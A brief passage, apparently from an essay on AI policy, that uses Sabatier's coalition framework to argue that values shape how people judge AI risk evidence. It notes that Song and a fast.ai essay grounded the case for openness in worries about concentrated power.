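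Values may also affect what people think the evidence shows. Sabatier argues that people interpret information through their existing beliefs, so opposing coalitions can draw different conclusions from the same study. A person who dislikes regulation may find reasons to think that AI is harmless, and a person who distrusts technology companies may be too quick to believe a frightening prediction. In such cases, a person's estimate of the danger comes partly from their values and is not an independent cause of their position.

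Neither Song nor the fast.ai essay based the case for openness on AI being harmless. The essay's warning about concentrated power did not depend on AI being safe.
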